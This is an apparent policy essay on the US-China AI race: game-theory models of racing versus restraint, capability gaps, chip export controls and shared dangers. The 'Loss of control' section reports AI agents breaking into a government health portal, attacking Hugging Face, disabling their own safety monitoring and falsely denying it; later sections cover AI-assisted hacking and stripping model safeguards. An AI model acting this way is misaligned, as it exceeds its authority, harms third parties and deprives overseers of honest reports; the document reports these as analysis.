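Sceptics can accept these tests and still distrust the talks, because officials learn from the questions the other side asks and the subjects it avoids. Incident warnings could be especially revealing. If China reported that one of its models had broken out of a test system through an unknown software flaw, American officials would learn that China had a model capable of finding such flaws. A government that feared giving this away might report only what its rival had already noticed.

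A country that is behind could also use talks to catch up, by holding out the prospect of an agreement so that its rival postpones new chip controls. Americans have some reason to suspect China of this, because Shen Weizhong has said that two more years of stability would help it prepare for a showdown. The United States could use the delay too, since it is paying for new mines to reduce its dependence on Chinese metals.

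Buying time is a much bigger problem for the full position than for the limited one. If both countries agreed to divide the gains and so slowed their laboratories, but one was only pretending, the other could lose its lead. Under Bessent's plan, both keep building, and the United States can tighten its chip controls whenever it likes. Talks may still restrain a government informally, as Trump's delay of arms sales to Taiwan suggests, but they did not stop his officials from proposing new tariffs within days of the Shenzhen meeting.

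The two governments can limit what a warning reveals by agreeing on its contents beforehand. The sender could name the affected network and say that nobody had intended an attack, without describing the model involved. The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the warning.

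## When each side would do better to cooperate

People who want the United States to win the AI race and people who want it to cooperate with China mostly agree that winning would be valuable and that a catastrophe would be terrible. They disagree about how valuable winning is, how likely a catastrophe is and what China would do. A simple game-theory model shows how these three factors combine, and at what point a country would do better to hold back than to race.

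### The same stakes at two levels of danger

Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers here are only illustrative. If both hold back, each gets 60. The winner of a race gets 100 and the loser gets −20. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, gives both −100. A country that races alone wins unless it causes a catastrophe. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 40 on average.

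Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one side races alone and 20% if both race, because they then take less care. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 if one side races alone, and 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 if both race. The right-hand column below uses 30% and 40% instead.

| A country's choice, and its rival's | Lower danger | Higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| Races while the rival holds back | 80 | 40 |
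| Holds back, and so does the rival | 60 | 60 |
| Races, and so does the rival | 12 | −16 |
| Holds back while the rival races | −28 | −44 |

When the danger is lower, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (80 against 60) or races (12 against −28). Both therefore race and get 12 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. When the danger is higher, the game is a stag hunt. Racing alone yields only 40, so a country does better to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race.

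Let *q* be the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 100(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 100 − 200*q*, which equals the 60 from mutual restraint when *q* is 20%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *q* is lower than that and a stag hunt if it is higher.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, derives a similar threshold by giving mutual restraint a payoff of zero. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The loser's payoff does not enter the calculation, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though a larger prize can. One commenter pointed out that a leader who hoped AI would stop ageing might value winning very highly.

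The dilemma can also return when states care about relative gains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows that if a state values its AI mainly by comparison with its rival's, pausing alone always makes it less secure.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. At the higher danger, restraint is worth 60*p* − 44(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 40*p* − 16(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when 20*p* is greater than 28(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 28/48, about 58%. A country that put the chance at 50% should race, although it would prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

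Neither government can work out *p* just by studying the other's interests. Restraint is in China's interest only if China expects American restraint, and American restraint depends on what Americans expect of China.

Some AI developers already say they would cooperate if their rivals did, as in a stag hunt. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei, despite his doubts about enforcement, said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use the exchange to introduce a model of such a pause. These remarks are weak evidence about governments, and a company head risks little by endorsing a pause that nobody expects.

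### Dealing with each other more than once

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two countries may hold back if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each round is a contest over one generation of AI models, with the lower-danger payoffs. Both hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. Cheating gains a country 20 at once (80 instead of 60) but costs it 48 in every later round (12 instead of 60). If it gives the next round a weight *w* compared with the present one, restraint pays when

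48*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 20

which requires a weight of at least 20/68, or about 0.29.

The weight depends on how much a government cares about the future and how likely it thinks the agreement is to survive. If it values the next round at 90% of the present one, the agreement needs about a one-in-three chance of surviving each round. A government that expects lasting hostility may estimate a lower chance, because it thinks a new president or a crisis over Taiwan will soon end the agreement.

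Cooperation loses this support if the countries expect to settle the contest once. If the first to build superintelligence can dictate terms from then on, the loser never gets a chance to retaliate, so each country is back to comparing 80 with 60. Repeating the contest for a known number of rounds does not help either. Neither country will hold back in the last round, so neither can threaten to punish cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

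Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the case in between. In their model for the research organisation RAND, two countries invest at a normal or an accelerated pace, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive in any round and end the game. With only one round, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

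where *A* is the value of getting AGI first, *B* the value of getting it second, *x* the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and *c* the cost of the danger that acceleration brings to both. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The gain is a quarter of 80, or 20. Mutual caution is stable only if the danger costs each country more than that.

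When there are many rounds, the returns from ordinary AI before AGI arrives also matter. Suppose the loss from the danger is only 10, and each country has to stick to one pace until AGI arrives. Caution can still be stable, but a careful country must earn more in each round than it would by accelerating alone. It must earn at least 1.1 more if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 10 more if the chance is 50%. This is hard to achieve, since accelerating would normally bring in more money. If the countries can punish cheating and AGI is a long way off, it is enough that both earn more when both are careful than when both accelerate.

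### Cutting corners to win

A country that decides to race must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work starts from. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

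For two teams and a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

For five fully hostile teams, the figures are 80% or more. They are so high partly because the maximum skill is set at 1, which lets a team make up for any lack of skill by abandoning safety. If the maximum is 4, the figures for two fully hostile teams fall to 0%, 8% and 23%.

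The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know their positions, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between them. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (an enmity of 1) therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster.

In this model, the state with the better score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a number for decisiveness, or how reliably a lead brings victory. A state whose score is 0.5 higher after the deduction for safety wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 95% if it is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more.

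Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may find that one is far ahead and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness makes the race safer on balance unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, the effect reverses at a decisiveness of 6.

They illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages, hoping to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The Americans could not see the real gap, feared they were losing and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, the gap was small and visible. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United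 States rushed to launch its own within four months. Both cases fit the model, but they hardly test it because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

### How bad a catastrophe has to look

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a bitter rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. One state still wins in the end, even after a pause. The paper measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states, its formulas give the following thresholds.

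| Assumptions | Only racing is stable if a catastrophe costs less than | Each pauses whatever the other does if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and a lone racer wins 82% of the time | 1.6 times the benefit of winning | 8.9 times |
| The same, but the loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |
| The winner takes everything, but a lone racer wins only 68% of the time | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |

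Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt, meaning each side does best by holding back, but only if the other does too. Restraint is easier if the winner shares the benefits with the loser, or if there is more doubt that racing would succeed.

A lead makes the leading state more willing to join a mutual pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other assumptions as in the first row. The leader would join a pause if a catastrophe were at least 0.4 times as bad as winning would be good, while the laggard would join only if it were at least 2.8 times as bad. If the lead is larger still, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

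Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would bring a pause closer. But much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the military advantage used to justify a race to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous, and that a greater advantage would bring greater danger. If superintelligence would give its first owner the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects, a rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would also be a mortal danger if it escaped control, and the few people who commanded it could overthrow their own government.

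This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, but it is much weaker against a government that only wants to be somewhat richer and better armed than its rival. The prospect of unlimited power at home also would not deter every leader.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper prints the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side does. With the two swapped, restraint is the better choice if the other side is at least 11% likely to hold back, far below the 58% in the earlier example. The threshold is lower because they assume that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race.

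Katzke and Futerman accept that fear of extinction does not always deter a country from building superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, when the winner takes nearly everything, racing is the only rational strategy, however large the shared danger. A greater danger even widens the range of conditions in which rational players race although they expect it to leave them worse off, which the paper calls the suicide region.

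The worked example shows how shared danger can fail to deter a country from racing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *q* whether one country races or both do. If a country's rival is racing, joining in is then worth 60(1 − *q*) more than holding back, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Shared danger deters a country only if that country thinks its rival might hold back, or if its own racing would noticeably increase the risk.

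At least one model of a race over time gives a less bleak result. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up during the race could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Slowing down in step

Countries can also adjust their speed as they go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that do this, and think the results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of it. Companies that pace themselves advance until they are level with safety research, then move forward at the same rate.

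When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At moderate levels both racing and pacing are stable, and at high levels pacing remains stable but all-out racing does not. The boundaries between these levels depend on how fast safety research advances. In one version of the model, pacing becomes possible at a danger of 0.5 (in the model's units) if safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and at 0.1 if it advances at nine-tenths of that speed. With faster safety research, a company gives up less by staying safe, so its rival has less to gain by breaking away. This is a reason for governments to fund safety research even without an agreement to slow down.

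Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and the longer that delay, the larger the lead a side that cheats can build before its rival can respond. When the danger is moderate, pacing fails once the delay passes a certain length.

In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each company also thinks the other may be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster comes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational companies nearly always stop. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because it tempts each company to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that detection helps again once it is fast enough.

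### Does sharing easily make AI a stag hunt?

The philosophers Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI is already a stag hunt. In their view, a race is a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and neither can keep from the other. AI models are the reverse, because an American company can shut out Chinese users, but if it lets them in, Americans can still use the model. Babic and Wong say some economists call such a situation a stag hunt. The stag would be the gains from trade in AI and from avoiding dangerous mistakes.

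But whether a game is a stag hunt depends on how each side ranks the outcomes, and how easily a good can be shared does not determine that ranking. In the worked example, AI models are equally easy to share at both levels of danger, yet the game is a prisoner's dilemma at one of them. The two countries are also competing for some things that are hard to share, such as scarce chips and a military lead.

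Babic and Wong compare AI with a different game, chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants to keep going if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other keeps going. The worked example turns into chicken if a lone racer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and two racers have a 60% chance. Racing together is then worth −44, which is worse than the −28 from being left behind. Even if AI is not a game of chicken, it could still be a prisoner's dilemma.

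Their point about commerce is better than their definition. Suppose a country that raced would lose its AI trade with the other. At the lower danger, racing alone is worth 80 and mutual restraint 60, so losing more than 20 in trade would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a country that can race and still keep the trade has no such reason to hold back. The argument is also weaker after years of decoupling, because there is less trade to lose.

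### Five conditions for cooperation

1. Both governments have to see the danger. Suppose Washington believes in the higher danger of the worked example and Beijing in the lower. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, will race too. Each must therefore also know what the other believes. American signals have been mixed. In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records. The same month, Amodei called for slower development to let safety research catch up, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support work on the tools this would need.

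2. The race should not be so close that a small sacrifice of safety could decide it. A wider gap lets the leader slow down, but the laggard must be willing to accept it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Both sides can also misjudge the gap, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they would count missiles.

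3. Each side has to trust the other enough, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. If the chances of catastrophe in the stag hunt rise to 40% for a lone racer and 50% for two, the trust required falls from 58% to 35%. If losing is worth −60 instead of −20, it rises to 69%. A believable promise not to crush the loser would therefore make restraint easier even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

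4. Both must expect to keep dealing with each other. They could divide one enormous promise into smaller ones, for example by agreeing limits for each new generation of models instead of forswearing superintelligence for ever. Each would then have something to lose by cheating early. This works only if no single generation is enough to win outright.

5. Each must be able to check on the other, and quickly. In the repeated game, a country that cheats gains 20 in one round before its rival responds. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheat gains 20 twice, and the weight each country must give the next round rises from 0.29 to 0.54. An agreement that would survive with prompt detection could fail with slow detection, even if every cheat were caught in the end.

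## How far ahead the United States is, and which AI dangers both countries share

Each country's willingness to hold back depends partly on how close the race is and how much danger its leaders see. In the second half of 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. The American lead in computing power is wider and may explain much of the gap between the models.

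### The gap in test scores

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of skills such as coding, physics and office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher score that day, with 58, while three other American flagship models had 53, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Kimi also beat V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had released a few days earlier, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

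The gap looks wider in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (December 2026). It puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, whose parameters are not public, and gives it a score of 46 to 47 on the same index. Those figures may come from a different setting of the model or another version of the index.

Other analysts express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Such figures can make the gap look smaller than it is, because scores bunch together near the top of a test.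 If one model solves 97% of problems and another solves 94%, the gap is only three points, but the second model fails twice as often.

Developers can also prepare a model for well-known tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tried to allow for this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It chose nine tests before seeing any results, and kept two of them unavailable to developers. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on public science and mathematics questions but fell far behind in other areas.

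| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CAISI's own selection) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI combined these results with a method that examiners use when pupils sit different papers. Each model has a capability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task is

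1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − capability))

The method estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Each additional 200 points means about three times the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

### The gap in months

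Analysts convert scores into time by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the delay at eight months. Based on the tests DeepSeek itself chose, the estimate would be about two months.

Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average covers the years before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to match an American model on a newer measure, the Progress Index, according to EconoTimes.

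Experts disagreed about how far behind China was after Kimi K3 came out. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had thought Chinese models were six to nine months behind but lowered his estimate to two or three. An unnamed Anthropic executive said six to 12 months that week, according to 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further and titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot's own figures did not quite support that. Of the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

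Some of this disagreement comes from when analysts measure the gap. Suppose the best Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind on the day it appears. The gap would grow from three months on release day to nine just before the next release, and would average six. Stoica's estimate and Epoch AI's average are therefore easier to reconcile than they look.

All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies are keeping stronger models to themselves, the true lead could be larger, though Chinese companies may be doing the same. Buyers also care about cost. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which may matter more to a business than a small difference in capability.

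Overall scores can also hide large differences in a single skill. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers, may explain this gap. American companies block most requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their public models' answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from.

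### Chips and export controls

The gap in computing power is harder to measure, because companies rarely disclose what they own. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. They thought their list covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different. American developers also have more money. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global.

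The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began considering sales of a weaker chip, Nvidia's H200, case by case. A seller must show that the computing power it exports will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the sales carry a 25% tariff.

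Chinese companies have found ways around the ban, one of which is smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, Amodei overestimated how hard it would be to smuggle chips on that scale.

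The other way is to rent computing power abroad. A Chinese developer could train its models in a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips without importing anything. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to Kimi K3. In May 2026 American officials issued guidance that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences to buy such chips, and said this had been the rule since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). The rule did not cover companies that only rented computing power.

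On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in overseas data centres. Anyone supplying American chips to an overseas data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives companies from China and other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving such companies must also identify their users. Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face extra licensing, because American officials think chips sold there are more likely to end up in China. Systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Existing customers will lose access unless they get a licence by 17 February 2027.

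A scandal partly explains the rule's timing. American and Singaporean officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The week before the rule came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as eager to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, so the thaw may have weakened the controls for a time. But Xi still met Trump three days after the new rule came out, and so far the two governments have tightened controls while continuing to talk.

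The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.ai, has postponed its GLM-5.5 model from November to the end of the year or later. These claims come from unnamed insiders, who may want to make the rule look harmful or excuse a late product. In the earlier example, if no other Chinese company filled the gap, a release every 12 months instead of every six would raise the average delay from six months to nine.

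Moonshot closed much of the gap with the help of American chips, which shows that export controls have been hard to enforce. Its success is little evidence of what Chinese companies could do without those chips, though people often cite China's progress as proof that the controls have failed. Chinese companies may now train their models at home and use overseas data centres only to run them, according to AIAIAI.FYI. American developers are also making distillation harder, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two pressures together as a serious threat. If Chinese releases keep to their old pace through 2027 despite both pressures, the case for the controls will be much weaker.

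### What China is trying to build

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI. The 2025 plan for spreading it through the economy aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for superintelligence. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also emphasises use in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), where she lists turning breakthroughs into practical applications first among China's strengths. She wrote it for a think tank run by a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of how Beijing wants others to see its aims than of the aims themselves.

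Company leaders talk differently. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said the company aims to build artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, called general intelligence only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such talk helps attract staff and investors, as it does in California. But Moonshot has also spent heavily. Its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and costs customers much more than DeepSeek's early models did. A company that wanted only a cheap, widely used model would be unlikely to build the largest open-weight model in the world.

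On the other hand, Moonshot then gave the model away. A company that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would not publish its best work for rivals to copy. This is a good argument that China is not racing for dominance, but it only holds while China is behind. A follower gains users and goodwill by publishing and has little to lose, and it might stop publishing once it was ahead. A document attributed to DeepSeek, which EconoTimes reported on in December, is slight evidence of this. It sets out three tiers for new models, based on how they compare with the best open-weight and frontier models, and conditions for publishing the weights.

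The German broadcaster DW attributes the Chinese preference for open models built on "good enough" technology partly to American chip controls. But in April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo also called for attention to the development of general AI, using a phrase that can mean either human-level AI or merely general-purpose AI.

Most likely, the Chinese government mainly wants AI to be widely used and independent of American suppliers, while several Chinese companies want superintelligence but lack the chips to pursue it at full speed. The government's use of scarce chips would be better evidence of its aims than any speech. If it took chips from hospitals and factories and gave them to one enormous training project, that would suggest it had come to share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes.

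### Loss of control

AI systems have already acted against their operators' wishes, though the harm so far has been small. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In June one of these agents broke into an Australian government health portal, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fended them off with some effort, according to The Decoder.

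ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The list includes only what one company noticed and chose to publish, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. These cases also do not show that an AI could permanently escape human control. But the Australian breach shows that harm can cross borders. An American company's agent entered a foreign government's system, and that government could not have prevented the mistake at its source.

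A country can regulate its own laboratories and secure its networks against foreign agents, but neither measure protects it from a much more capable system that another country has lost control of. For now, China has more to fear from an American accident than the United States has from a Chinese one, because the most capable systems are American. The United States could do a great deal alone by making its own companies more careful. But if Chinese developers reach the same capabilities within eight months, American caution provides only about eight months of safety, unless those developers have learned to control such systems by then.

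### AI-assisted cyberattacks

The evidence of harm is strongest for AI-assisted hacking. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, nearly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody knows how many, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled attackers had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according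 to Newsweek.

Open-weight models make this a shared problem, because a criminal who downloads one can use it against a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, badly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, so the result may overstate the danger to a company with a security team.

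Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If the gap were the same for hacking, an American company that withheld a dangerous ability from the public would give defenders about four months to prepare before anyone could download a model with a similar ability. Tests suggest the gap is longer for hacking, but it would last only as long as Chinese developers were unable or unwilling to close it. Moonshot says it deliberately limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), though users may be able to remove the limit by retraining the model.

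Even so, a country can protect itself from cyberattacks better than from the other two dangers. The British centre said the autumn attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. Cooperation would help mainly with catching criminals abroad and sharing news of security flaws. Both governments want to stop criminals, but they don't want to end cyberattacks altogether, because they hack each other and neither wants to lose the ability.

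### Biological misuse

A dangerous pathogen would cross borders most easily. China reported the first cluster of COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019, and American officials confirmed a case in the United States three weeks later. An engineered epidemic would harm both countries wherever it started, and neither could be confident of escaping one it used against the other.

A country acting alone could only partly defend itself. Its government can stockpile vaccines, watch for outbreaks and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, but it cannot make foreign sellers check theirs or control a model's output once people have downloaded it. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on American models. It also warned that users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can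 get around even strong safeguards. American open-weight models have the same weakness.

But the evidence that AI has raised this risk is weaker than the evidence on cyberattacks. Most of it comes from tests of what models know, and making a pathogen also takes skill, equipment and materials. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger biological safeguards to a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make one, though neither claimed to have proof. The case for cooperation depends on how terrible and widely shared the harm would be, even if it is unlikely.

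### What Trump and Xi have said

Xi's language about AI has hardly changed, while Trump's has varied with the occasion. The September quotations below are from Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), and the November statements are from EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

| | Trump | Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | Wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" and says "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department | The two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which must stay under human control |
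| Shenzhen, November | Opposes global rules that could stifle AI, but says it has harmful elements that need careful management | The two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

Earlier in September, Trump had called fears about AI a hoax. But in China's account of the Washington meeting, he said AI concerned the future of humanity and the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had published no account by the next morning, so the Chinese foreign ministry is the only source for these more cautious remarks. Trump spoke publicly of harmful elements in November, which is better evidence of his caution. Prosecutors can deter criminals, but they act after the harm and are little use against a system that misbehaves without anyone intending it to.

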